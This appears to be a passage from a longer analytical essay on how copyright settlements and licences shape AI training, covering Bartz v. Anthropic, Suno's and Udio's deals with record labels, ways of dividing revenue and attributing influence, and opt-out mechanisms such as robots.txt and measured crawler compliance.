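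The first payments have gone out. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, they were expected in the week of 23 November 2026 and were to cover about 70% of each award. *Next Steps in Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), from TAA, an association of textbook and academic authors, put this first round at $2,203.56 a book. On 7 December, Ingham's *Bloomsbury receives £7.2m first payout from Anthropic settlement* (2026) reported that Bloomsbury, a large publisher, had received £7.2 million, or about $9.3 million. Bloomsbury had told investors in July, in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved*, that 14,087 of its titles were on the list. If it had received half of $2,203.56 for each, the total would have been about $15.5 million. Disputes may explain part of the gap, since the first round covered only books whose owners agreed on how to divide the money.

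### What the judges checked

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in American federal courts. Before approving a settlement, a judge must find that it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers whether class members had proper notice, whether their representatives served them well, whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, and whether the relief is adequate and treats members equitably.

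These checks had some effect in *Bartz*. Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025) reports that Alsup refused to approve the deal at a first hearing on 8 September 2025. He wanted to know how the lawyers would inform the class and how authors and publishers would split the money. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September, after the lawyers supplied more detail. He kept correcting the notice afterwards and, among other changes, had the lawyers remove language that guaranteed readers a payment.

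The administrator sent notice to 594,945 people and companies who might own rights in the books. For about 506,000 of them, or 85%, the notice was not returned as undeliverable. Martínez-Olguín stressed that this group was connected with 99.5% of the listed works. Most books have more than one possible owner, so a notice that reached a publisher could count for a book whose author never got one. The law allows this because it requires the best practicable notice, and Alsup noted that it does not require every class member to receive it.

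All the lead plaintiffs were authors or companies that authors had set up. Alsup reasoned that authors and publishers shared an interest in stopping unauthorised copying, and that how they divided the proceeds was mostly a side issue, though he warned that the lack of a publisher might become a problem. But the loudest complaints came from authors. Many resented the default for most books, which was an equal split with the publisher. In September 2026 Writer Beware reported that publishers were making incorrect claims on authors' shares, and that the administrator had doubled the time for disputing a claim to 60 days.

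This matters for premise 2, that the people who bargain speak for the people affected. A group can be united against a developer and still disagree about what it wants from the developer's product. In the comments on the *Settlement Update*, one reader said that a relative with several books in the case was happy for Claude to draw on them in its answers, while others were disgusted by the whole affair. Three authors could represent all these people in a claim about piracy, but it is hard to see how the same three could represent them on what Claude should do.

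To test whether the bargaining was at arm's length, the judges looked for signs that the class's lawyers had put their own interests ahead of their clients', such as a term returning unclaimed money to the defendant or a promise by the defendant not to contest the lawyers' fees. They found neither. The lawyers had also agreed to take their fees only as class members were paid. Both sides had seen extensive evidence before signing, so each could negotiate on an informed basis.

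To decide whether the relief was adequate, Martínez-Olguín compared the payment with what the class could realistically expect from a trial, allowing for delay, appeals and the risk of losing. Bargaining theory calls this expected outcome without a deal the disagreement point. She didn't ask whether the disagreement point was itself fair, for example whether an author with an unregistered copyright should have a much weaker claim than one with a registered copyright. She also didn't have to ask whether the class would have preferred a different kind of deal. A judge can reject a class settlement but can't write a new one for the parties.

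### Objectors and outsiders

Some objectors wanted a different kind of deal. They asked for new licensing schemes, for Claude to credit its sources, for an end to training on scanned books, and for Anthropic to delete its models. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement and the remedies available under it. This is legally unsurprising, since the remaining claim was about pirated files and Alsup had already ruled that training was lawful. But a requirement to credit sources is a rule about how a model should behave, which makes it the closest thing in the case to a value specification. The objectors who proposed it had no part in the negotiations, and the settlement process provided no way to consider it on its merits.

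Many other objectors, including Garzanti, Longanesi and several other Italian publishers, asked the court to widen the class or add books to the list. Martínez-Olguín struck objections from anyone outside the class, because people who are not bound by a settlement have no standing to oppose it. They have also released no claims, so they can still sue. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* observes that the most substantial objections came from these outsiders, and that some copyright owners had already brought their own cases. But an author who failed to register a book in time cannot get statutory damages, and without them a lawsuit over one pirated novel would almost certainly cost more than it could recover.

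The novelist Laura Esquivel, who wrote *Like Water for Chocolate*, was in the class but wanted to leave. She heard about the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, one day after the deadline to opt out. She and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, spoke to a lawyer two days later. Castells sent his opt-out request on 16 February, but Esquivel had a stroke and could not send hers until 30 March. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, told the court that she could not understand the notice and that no Spanish translation had been provided. The settlement website has versions in English and French.

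Martínez-Olguín accepted both requests for excusable neglect. She refused the other late requests, including one from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills to whom the administrator had written three times. Both decisions seem reasonable, but Esquivel was able to leave the settlement because she had a friend who followed the news and a lawyer she could call within days. Another Spanish-speaking novelist who could not read the same letter and had no such help would have given up the same claims. The judge could excuse Esquivel and still find the notice the best practicable because she assessed the notice plan as a whole but each excuse individually.

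Alsup had described the standard for notice as what someone who really wanted to inform an absent person would do. By that standard, notice to a novelist in Mexico should probably be in Spanish. Even if silence can sometimes count as permission, it can hardly do so when the person could not read what she was being asked. Esquivel and Castells are now among about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement and are suing Anthropic themselves.

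### For and against settling

In "Against Settlement", published in 1984, the Yale law professor Owen Fiss argued that courts should be less eager for parties to settle. Reformers were promoting settlement as cheaper and friendlier than a trial. Fiss compared it to plea bargaining, in which a defendant gives up a trial under pressure and the court saves time. He worried that the poorer side would settle for too little, that representatives would consent for people who had never authorised them, and that judges would have no sound basis for supervising the deal later. He also thought that courts exist to interpret the law and give force to the public values in it, which settlement does not do, and that two parties can end their dispute without achieving justice.

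The worry about money has little force for the class members here, because their lawyers paid for the case and stood to earn nothing if they lost. If fear pushed either side to settle, it was more likely Anthropic, which faced damages that could have ruined it.

Fiss's point about consent is more telling. He recognised that a judgment also binds people who took no part in the case, but its authority comes from the law, because a judge has tested the representatives' arguments against independent standards. A settlement gets its authority from agreement, so it matters much more whether the people it binds agreed. In *Bartz*, three authors and two law firms reached terms for the owners of 482,460 books. Instead of asking each owner, the settlement relied on notice and the right to opt out, and Esquivel's case shows how weak those substitutes can be.

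Supervision was easy because the main terms are a payment and the destruction of some files. Martínez-Olguín kept authority over how the parties carry out the deal and withheld a tenth of the lawyers' fees until they account for the money. Fiss's concern would be much more serious for an agreement about how a model behaves. Developers replace their models often, so someone would eventually ask a judge what the old terms mean for a new system. Without a trial, the judge would have no findings about what originally went wrong and would have to guess what the parties meant.

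As for justice, *Bartz* does better than Fiss might have feared, because Alsup ruled on fair use and published his reasons before the parties settled. But they settled before any appeal, so no higher court reviewed that ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. No jury decided whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully, and no trial will now establish which books went into which models. Anthropic resisted giving this information during the case and took back a spreadsheet it had already handed over. Alsup wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had used parts of the pirated collections to train various models. In the settlement, Anthropic states that nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. Both statements can be true if the models Alsup referred to were never released commercially, but the public has only Anthropic's statement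 as evidence of that.

The legal scholar Carrie Menkel-Meadow defended settlement in a 1995 article, "Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?" She argued that a dispute belongs first of all to the people who have it, and that they may care more about being paid soon than about clarifying the law for strangers. Differences in wealth also affect trials, which tend to produce a winner and a loser where a negotiated solution could give both sides more of what they need. She accepted that some cases need a public ruling, and thought the useful questions were when and how to settle.

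Her argument fits the payments in *Bartz* well, since an author may reasonably prefer $1,500 in 2026 to helping establish a legal principle after years of appeals. The other terms fit it less well, because she argues that one of the main attractions of settlement is that the parties can agree on things no court would order. Anthropic and the authors could have agreed on a licensing scheme or a way of crediting sources, but they agreed on cash and the deletion of files, which is close to what a court might have ordered anyway.

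The class action itself may be partly responsible. Alsup approved of the release because it was narrow, and contrasted it with the Google Books settlement, which another judge had rejected for giving up future claims. This caution protects absent owners from losing rights they never knew they had. It also makes bargaining about the future risky for their representatives, since a developer that accepts limits on its models will usually want some protection from later lawsuits in return. A settlement that did more to shape Claude's behavior would have been harder to get approved.

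### What the claims rate shows

By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. Participation in class actions averages below 10% by some estimates. Only 350 owners had validly opted out in time, which excluded 1,802 works, or 0.37% of the list. The court received 54 objections or comments, and Martínez-Olguín described the class's response as "overwhelmingly favorable".

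These figures are less favourable than they look, because most owners could get money only by making a claim. An owner who did nothing would still lose the right to sue. Opting out meant finding a lawyer and suing Anthropic alone or with a small group. The deadline for opting out was 9 February, but the deadline for claims was 30 March. Anyone who first heard of the settlement between those dates, as Esquivel did, could ordinarily only claim the money or get nothing. A claim made in those weeks is therefore not evidence that the owner preferred the settlement to a lawsuit.

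The rate also counts books rather than people, so a book counts as claimed even if its publisher filed and its author did not. A single company may file for thousands of books. Bloomsbury's titles alone are almost 3% of the list, about eight times as many as all the timely opt-outs. For roughly 40,000 books, nobody had claimed or opted out. Their owners gave up their claims for no payment, and their share goes to those who claimed.

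A high claims rate is better evidence that the notice worked. Alsup had said that an unexpectedly low rate would suggest that many owners had never heard of the settlement, so it is reasonable to infer from a high rate that most had. Few owners opted out, which suggests that most of those who understood the choice preferred the deal to suing. If thousands of informed owners had thought their claims were worth far more than $3,000, more of them would probably have opted out, particularly since lawyers were willing to represent those who did. But this preference reflects what owners thought a lawsuit was worth, and they could have held it whatever they thought of AI.

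The settlement would have revealed more if it had given owners a choice of terms, like the singers' choice between more money and a promise about their voices. On the claim form, owners stated what rights they had in a book and how to divide the money. The form could also have offered them a choice between $3,000 and $2,500 plus a credit whenever Claude drew on their book, though Anthropic might have refused to give the credit or found it technically impossible.

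## Licences and revenue shares that change the model

Anthropic paid for its past downloads and kept its models, but Suno's settlement with Warner required Suno to build new models and switch off the old ones. The Suno settlement is therefore a better test of premise 4, that a developer can carry a bargained term into the AI system. It should at least show whether a bargain can change the system.

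### From a lawsuit to a new model

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno in a federal court in Boston in June 2024. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the companies listed only 560 recordings, as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. Suno answered that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included theirs, and argued that this was fair use.

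Warner settled with Suno on 25 November 2025. Suno agreed to replace its models and limit downloads. Music Business Worldwide reported that people with free accounts would no longer be able to download their songs, and that paying customers would have a monthly limit but could buy more downloads. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing service, from Warner. eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno* noted that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Even disclosed terms would be hard to interpret, because part of the price of Songkick could have been payment for the music.

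Deals followed with BMG and with Believe, which distributes recordings for independent artists and owns TuneCore, a service through which musicians release their own songs. On 9 September 2026, the day after Believe announced its deal, Suno launched its v6 models and retired the earlier ones. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) that the company had trained v6 from scratch on different data. This matters because an old model given further training on licensed songs would have started with weights shaped by the disputed recordings. The licensed music at launch was Warner's, and Axios reported that Suno was only then adding songs from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists.

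Suno had already capped monthly downloads, and it has committed to audio watermarking and fingerprinting. A watermark is a hidden signal in a song that software can detect. A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that software can match against a database. These tools help identify AI-generated songs and copies of existing ones, but neither they nor the download caps change what the model has learned.

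The new training data is a much deeper change than the retirement of the old models, which Suno would probably have replaced eventually because developers do so regularly. Suno already had tens of millions of recordings for free, and would be unlikely to have started again without Universal's and Sony's catalogues unless the law or a contract pushed it to. The pending lawsuits also pushed it in that direction, so the Warner agreement was not the only cause.

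It is harder to tell what Suno did. Constantin points out that the company has not disclosed which catalogues it used, how much of them it used, or how it carried out the training. Warner may have negotiated a right to check, but outsiders have to take Suno's word. The public has learned more about Suno's training from the lawsuit than from the settlement. Universal and Sony stayed in court, where each side must show the other its evidence, so they got access to the training data for the old models and found more than 60,000 further recordings of theirs.

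### What the old models left behind

Brody also told Axios that v6 incorporates what Suno learned from its earlier models about the technology and about users' preferences. Suno generates two versions of every song a user asks for, records signals about which one the user prefers, and uses them to learn which elements of a song people are likely to enjoy. This is a form of learning from human feedback in which the raters are customers making songs for themselves.

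More than 100 million people have used Suno. Together they may have more influence than Warner over how its songs sound, although none of them negotiated for it. Warner helped determine what the model could learn from, and users' choices between songs helped shape which parts of what it had learned it would tend to produce. But users can't attach conditions to those choices, which express only a preference for one song over another. A session singer who wants the model to stop imitating session singers can't convey that by picking the better of two songs.

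On 18 September, nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony sued Suno again. In August, Judge F. Dennis Saylor had refused to let them add the newly found recordings to the first case. 葉 (2026) reported in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* that the labels called v6 the fruit of a poisonous tree. They argue that training a new model on an infringing model's output disguises the infringement instead of ending it. According to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), they object to Suno's use of both the old models' songs and the preference signals.

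Suno rejects the accusation. It told Music Business Worldwide that the user data in v6 is preference data, not audio that users uploaded. That answer does not cover audio that Suno's own models generated. A system presumably has to process a song to learn which elements of it people enjoy, and many of the songs that users compared came from the old models. In Begeek's account of Suno's reply, the company trained v6 on its users' creations as well as their preferences, which would probably include many of those songs.

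A choice between two songs conveys at most one bit of information, which is far too little to reproduce a recording. But millions of complete songs from an old model could convey much of what it had learned, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones for this reason. An agreement to retire a model can therefore leave much of its influence in place unless the agreement also covers the model's outputs and the data from users' reactions to them.

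Universal and Sony can now threaten Suno with much larger damages than they could in 2024. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 a work, the original 560 recordings could have brought $84 million. The 60,202 recordings in the new suit could bring about $9 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* put Suno's value at $5.4 billion after it raised money in June. A court is unlikely to award the maximum for every song, but under the settlement formula even a small chance of it would considerably raise the amount Suno would have to pay to settle.

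*Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (PayAuthors, 2026) summarises the company's response of 20 October. Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube with a downloading tool, denies that this was unlawful, and accuses the labels of trying to extend a monopoly over music. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

### Universal's different bargain

Universal did settle its lawsuit with Suno's rival Udio, in October 2025. The two companies announced a licensed service in which fans would customise and share music inside the platform, an arrangement the industry calls a walled garden. Udio almost immediately stopped users from downloading their songs, then, after complaints, gave them 48 hours to retrieve what they had already made. Some users had paid for the download feature, and none were consulted about the agreement that removed it.

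Warner settled with both start-ups within a week, first with Udio (Bloomberg Government, *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio*, 2025) and then with Suno. Universal settled only with Udio, and Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) suggests why. Udio agreed to replace its generator of generic music with a service for remixing songs by participating artists. Suno plans to offer such remixes too, but will keep its generic generator, and its paying customers can still take their songs elsewhere.

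Universal has not confirmed this explanation, and the start-ups may also have offered it different amounts of money. Universal had similar claims against both companies but settled with the one that would keep AI music away from the streaming services where its own recordings compete. If the explanation is right, Universal seems to care about where AI songs are distributed as well as how the model learned to make them, which a price alone would not have shown.

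Sony has settled with neither company. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*, it sued Udio again in July 2026 over more than 30,000 recordings and argued that Udio's "belated embrace of licensing" underscored how unlawful the earlier copying had been. Each licence a developer buys can strengthen the case of the owners who have not sold one, so a developer that moves to licensing gradually may weaken its defence in the remaining lawsuits.

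### Who decides about use, output and pay

A licence involves at least three decisions: whether the developer may train on a work, what the model may then produce, and who gets the money. Different people can make these decisions, so a promise that artists are in control may apply to only one of them.

MLex's *Warner Music, Suno reach licensing agreement to settle US copyright claims* (2025) reproduces a press release in which Suno said artists and songwriters would have full control over whether and how their "names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions" appear in new AI-generated music. The list does not mention recordings, and the statement covers the model's output, not its training. Warner determined which recordings to supply. Even if a singer refuses to let fans generate songs in her voice, her recordings may therefore still have helped teach the model how singers like her sound.

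She may also have to wait for her money. Constantin reported that the labels were earning from launch day, while artists would be paid for taking part in products that did not yet exist. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* noted that Suno had not set a firm launch date for those products or a formula for paying artists.

Believe gives its artists more say, since its deal covers only those who consent. But artists can have little control over what they consent to. Symphonic, another distributor for independent musicians, also asks for consent, and Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) examined the terms of its general AI licensing programme. An artist has to license everything in her account or nothing, so she could not hold back just one song about her late father, for example. She also cannot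 freely change her mind while her distribution contract lasts. Licences that Symphonic has already issued can continue after she leaves, and nobody can simply remove her music from a trained model.

Book publishers differ on whether they ask authors before licensing their work to AI developers. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, the copyright specialist Bill Rosenblatt names Taylor & Francis, Wiley, Oxford University Press and HarperCollins among the publishers with AI licences. In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors individually whether they would accept $2,500 for a three-year licence to certain non-fiction books, and it left out the books of those who declined. Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, gave Microsoft access to its content that year without asking its authors, some of whom complained that they had learned of the deal from the news and could not opt out. Cambridge University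 Press, which publishes many of the same kinds of books, wrote to its authors and asked them to opt in.

Copyright ownership explains much of this. Academic authors often transfer their copyright to the publisher, while novelists and popular writers usually keep theirs and license particular uses. A publisher that owns the rights has no legal need to ask the author's permission, and much the same is true of an online platform that sells access to its users' posts. A publisher can still ask more people than it has to, as Cambridge did.

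Authors whom the publisher asks individually can refuse a licence, but they still have little power to change its terms. A HarperCollins author could accept or refuse the $2,500, but had no leverage to demand that the model cite her book. Warner was able to demand that Suno replace its models, but the artists it acted for had not voted on the demand.

Terms about what a model may produce are rarer, and mostly concern copying. HarperCollins' offer reportedly limited a model to reproducing 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. An engineer can test a limit like this, or Suno's block on direct requests for a known artist's likeness, by trying many prompts, which may be one reason companies agree to such terms.

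### Dividing the money

Brody told Axios that Suno shares revenue with rightsholders, but declined to give the terms. The arithmetic of such deals is simple. If a product earns *R* and the owners are entitled to a fraction *s* of it, they have a pool of *sR* to divide. Owner *i* receives

*sR* × *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *w*ᵢ is the owner's weight. The weight could be the number of works that the owner supplied, the number of times that users chose those works, or an estimate of how much the works influenced the model's output.

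Suppose a music generator earns $500,000 in a month and owes 20% of it, so the pool is $100,000. A large label supplied 9,000 recordings, a small label 900, and an independent singer 100. Users can also remix particular tracks. Of 10,000 remixes, 6,000 use the large label's tracks, 1,000 the small label's and 3,000 the singer's. A software tool estimates that the large label accounts for 70% of the influence on everything the product generates, the small label for 20% and the singer for 10%.

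| Basis for the weights | Large label | Small label | Singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue size | $90,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Use in remixes | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Estimated influence | $70,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The singer's income varies by a factor of thirty across the rows, though her songs and the model stay the same. She gets less if she releases her music through a distributor. Under its standard AI programme, Symphonic guarantees no minimum and keeps 20% of what it collects, which would leave her $8,000 of the $10,000 in the last row.

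Revenue shares based on catalogue size are easy to calculate, but they reward owners for padding their catalogues. Shares based on use work for remixes, where the user picks a track, but not for requests such as "a sad piano ballad", where the user doesn't pick one. Shares based on each track's influence on the output would cover both cases if that influence could be estimated reliably.

The choice of weights also has little effect on the model. As long as the pool is a fixed share of revenue, the developer pays $100,000 in every row and has no financial reason to favour one owner's style over another's. If owners instead charged different royalties per song, the developer could save money by steering the model towards the cheaper styles. So a revenue share can influence how a model behaves, though perhaps not in a way either side would have chosen.

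Collecting societies, which license the work of many songwriters at once and pass on the fees, have published some of their terms. In 2024 the German society GEMA proposed charging generative music services 30% of their net income, plus further payments when people stream or broadcast the results. The 30% is an asking price rather than a negotiated rate, but GEMA's bargaining position improved in July 2026, when a German court held that Suno had infringed copyright by training on protected works without permission, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. The Swedish society STIM launched a licence in 2025 that requires developers to use attribution software, which is meant to identify the works behind each output.

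### Tracing a song to its sources

In principle, researchers could measure a recording's influence by removing recording *z* from the training data, retraining the model, and seeing how much less likely the model is to produce a given song *y*. Doing this for each of 10,000 recordings would require training 10,000 more models.

A cheaper approach uses influence functions, an older statistical tool that the computer scientists Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates the effect from a single trained model:

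influence of *z* on *y* ≈ *g*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *g*(*z*) is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that shows how to adjust the weights to fit *z* better. *g*(*y*) is the equivalent list for *y*. *H* describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for some adjustments mattering far more than others. If the adjustments for the two songs are similar, the result is positive, meaning that training on *z* made *y* more likely.

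The mathematics behind this works best for simple models that have finished learning. In 2021 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates could be quite inaccurate for deep neural networks, depending on the network's depth and training. *H* is also far too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of weights. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated it in 2023 for language models with up to 52 billion weights, and found that influence was usually spread over many training passages. If music models are similar, most recordings would earn a tiny amount per song, and errors in the estimate could easily be larger than the payment.

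Even with unlimited computing power, the retraining test can also undervalue people whose work overlaps. Suppose two blues guitarists' recordings teach a model the same things. The product earns $90 from blues songs if at least one guitarist is in the training data, and nothing if neither is. Removing one guitarist doesn't change the revenue, so the test gives each of them zero, though together they are responsible for the whole $90.

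The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles this better. It considers every order in which the guitarists could join the training data and averages what each one adds. Whoever comes first adds $90 and the other adds nothing, so each receives $45. The drawback is that this requires a separate model for every possible combination of works, which means 1,024 models for ten works.

Some software avoids these calculations by comparing a finished song with the training recordings and crediting the closest matches. But resemblance doesn't prove contribution, since two singers can sound alike because both learned from a third. Sonilo, an AI music start-up that signed a licence with Symphonic in November 2026, promises attribution reports to help identify and pay the owners who contributed. Such reports are better than nothing, but a musician credited with 10% would find it very difficult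 to show that she deserved 15%. The negotiation should also settle what counts as a contribution, because the software can't measure it until someone has defined it.

### Private deals as regulation

News publishers have signed many deals of their own. *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of them in the trade publication Press Gazette. The recent developments at the top of the November edition include eight deals, with prices for three. Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, while OpenAI's agreements with the publishers of the Times of India and the Indian Express could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with it. Over the same period, more than 30 American local newspaper companies, which together own 400 titles, sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

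Some publishers hope for influence as well as income. Rosenblatt quotes the chief executive of The Atlantic, who described its deal with OpenAI as a way to help shape the future of AI. Rosenblatt describes more modest terms in some deals, such as sending readers to the publisher's website or developing products together. These terms can change what a chatbot shows its users, but there is no sign that they have changed its values.

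In *The Pay-to-Train Paradigm*, Afiesh (2026) argues that such agreements have become a shadow regulatory system. Settlements impose fees, content restrictions and compliance requirements that developers must, in practice, meet to get training data. Copyright holders gain, and so do dominant developers, because smaller competitors can't afford the same terms. No legislature debated these rules, and in most cases no judge reviewed them.

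The Suno agreement fits this description fairly well. Its download limits apply to every Suno customer, and its terms affect musicians who never saw the contract. But a regulation would also bind Suno's competitors, whereas Warner's terms bind another developer only if it signs a similar agreement. Courts have also been more active than the argument implies. Judges in California, the Third Circuit and Munich have ruled on AI training, and Universal and Sony are still seeking another ruling in Boston.

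The technology lawyer Michael Weinberg is more worried about who gets the money. He thinks large media companies have enough legal and cultural power to demand far more than their works contribute to a model. They have no reason to set a standard for everyone else, since any dollar that goes to another creator is one they can't claim. He expects something like Spotify, where big labels and a few stars do well and most musicians earn fractions of a penny. Secret terms make this worse, because independent artists can't use the prices as a benchmark. Weinberg objects that companies justify these deals by saying that creators should be paid, when the deals probably make payment less likely for most creators. He doesn't himself think developers should pay everyone whose work they train on.

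The three news prices are consistent with this, since they all come from deals with large publishing groups. Believe and Symphonic are partial counterexamples, because they sell licences on behalf of musicians who could not negotiate with an AI company on their own. It is unclear whether those musicians will earn much.

Rosenblatt argues for licensing because courts and legislatures are slow, and copyright owners who offer simple licences early can avoid the years of litigation that followed Napster, the file-sharing service. His model is the Copyright Clearance Center, a non-profit that publishers set up in the 1970s to deal with photocopying. It sold companies a single licence for a large catalogue, and many bought one before any court required it. It has since added some AI uses to its annual licence. This kind of licensing reduces the advantage of large developers, because a start-up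 can buy one licence instead of hiring lawyers to negotiate hundreds. It would also help small owners if the organisation distributed the money fairly.

Bargaining has the advantage of speed, and Warner's settlement with Suno has so far done more than litigation for musicians who wanted Suno's old models gone. Suno retired those models less than ten months after settling, while the case that Universal and Sony began in June 2024 has still not produced a decision on fair use.

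Afiesh considers whether Congress should declare AI training to be fair use, require transparency and a way to opt out, or leave the deals alone. Transparency would address the most serious objections with the fewest drawbacks, because artists could see what their labels had agreed to and smaller owners would know what to ask for. Declaring training to be fair use would mean small developers no longer had to match large developers' licences, but it would also remove most of the owners' bargaining power. Warner could still have sold clean recordings and its artists' cooperation, but Suno probably would not have given up its old models for those.

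## Opting out: when silence counts as permission

Few people whose work trains AI models get an offer like the one HarperCollins made to its authors, and many can only opt out.

An opt-out gives an owner much less say than a negotiation would. A legislature or a developer sets the default, and she can refuse but can't propose a price, a credit or a limit on what the model does.

Opting out can still lead to a bargain, because the developer then needs the owner's permission. In the earlier example, a group's works sold for 60 if the developer needed permission and for nothing if it could lawfully use them without it. A newspaper with a valuable archive can therefore block developers and wait for offers. An illustrator whose pictures no developer would pay for separately can expect only to be left out, though that may be all she wants.

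It is harder to interpret the people who do nothing. Suppose training on the illustrator's pictures would cost her *L*, objecting would prevent a fraction *e* of that loss, and the trouble of objecting is worth *k* to her. Leaving aside any hope of payment, she has reason to object only if

*e* × *L* > *k*.

Silence is good evidence of indifference only where objecting is easy, effective and widely understood. If the training causes a person a loss of 20 and an objection would prevent a quarter of it, objecting is worth 5 to her. If objecting takes an afternoon that she values at 10, she will stay silent even though she still minds the training. If she has never heard of the opt-out rule, she will stay silent however large her loss is.

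### How an owner objects

The best-known opt-out is in European Union law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial AI developer, copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The permission does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved this use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works online. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. According to Open Future (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2025.

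The most common way to make a reservation is a robots.txt file, a convention that dates from 1994, long before the law. This short text file on a website tells crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, which pages they may visit. Its rules mostly name individual crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages many developers train on. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced an extra line for the file, "ai-train=no", which rules out AI training instead of a particular crawler.

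The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two alternatives to rules for whole websites. Owners can embed a reservation in a file, such as a photograph or a song, so that it stays with the file. They can also notify developers directly or enter their works in a central registry, which developers would check before training.

Newer formats let website owners attach conditions. With Really Simple Licensing, owners can state in machine-readable form which uses they permit and what they want in return, such as payment or acknowledgement. *terms.txt* (2026), a similar proposal, argues that site owners have been using robots.txt as if it were a licensing system when it can only express a preference. Machine-readable terms are closer to bargaining because they contain an offer, but there is no agreement until a developer accepts it.

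### Why objections miss their target

A robots.txt rule applies only to addresses on the site that hosts it, so it doesn't cover copies of a work posted elsewhere. An illustrator may block every AI crawler from her own website, but her pictures also appear on her clients' sites, in reviews of the books she illustrated and on fans' social media pages, and she can't edit the robots.txt files there. So *e* in the inequality above may be very small, even if every crawler obeys her.

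Reservations stored inside the file should solve this problem, but they often get lost. The Association of Photographers told the UK government that anyone can edit the data stored in a picture file and that platforms frequently remove it when someone uploads the picture. A registry would be more robust if software could recognise a work even after people had copied or renamed it. Pinsent Masons reported that a study for the European Commission found such technology could help owners opt out effectively. Someone would still have to build the registry, and owners would have to hear about it and enter their works.

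Timing is another problem. Opting out today doesn't remove a picture from copies that a dataset company made last year, or undo what a trained model has learned from it. A registry could keep the picture out of the next model, which could help a good deal because developers train new models often. Developers object, though. OpenAI told the UK government that if owners could opt out at any time, each training run would need a new legal review, creating a cycle of checking, removal and retraining.

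Owners who block crawlers by name must also know which developers to refuse. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of sites whose captioned images had been scraped into a dataset. About 11.6 million of the examples came from the fifty largest source domains. The site's file barred OpenAI's GPTBot from the whole site for 47% of these examples, but barred CCBot for only 27% and Anthropic's ClaudeBot for 19%. Some sites may have had a reason to treat the crawlers differently, but more likely, more people had heard of OpenAI. Sites could have blocked every crawler with one general rule, but few did, presumably because that would also hide them from search engines.

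An incomplete list of blocked crawlers can have no legal effect. In 2024, in a case that news publishers brought against a monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers did not adequately reserve their rights.

### Whether crawlers obey

Robots.txt can't keep crawlers out, so its effect depends on whether a crawler's operator obeys it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured compliance by placing four versions of the file on a busy university website for two weeks each. The versions ranged from almost no restrictions to a ban on every page for most crawlers. Under the full ban, an obedient crawler would request only the robots.txt file, so the researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that went to that file.

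GPTBot and ClaudeBot scored 100%. Bytespider scored 3%, and its owner ByteDance, which also owns TikTok, had made no promise to comply. Crawlers that collect AI training data averaged 77%, weighted by how often they visited, while those that serve AI search engines averaged 35%. One of the search crawlers, Applebot, scored 4%, although Apple says it respects robots.txt. Headless browsers, which load pages without displaying them and often conceal who is collecting the data, scored 1%.

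These results come from a single website. Some impostors also use the names of well-known crawlers, which may account for part of a company's low score. The high scores are less reassuring too, because a site owner can see that GPTBot stayed away but can't see whether OpenAI got her pages from somebody else. The test suggests only that the best-known American developers' training crawlers generally obey a complete ban, while many other crawlers don't.

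### Who opts out, and who decides

In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, published "Consent in Crisis", an audit of about 14,000 web domains that supplied text for three widely used training sets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text that sites restricted AI crawlers from using rose from almost none to more than 5% overall, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sources. The group also found that many sites' terms of service contradicted their robots.txt files, so a crawler that obeyed one could still violate the other.

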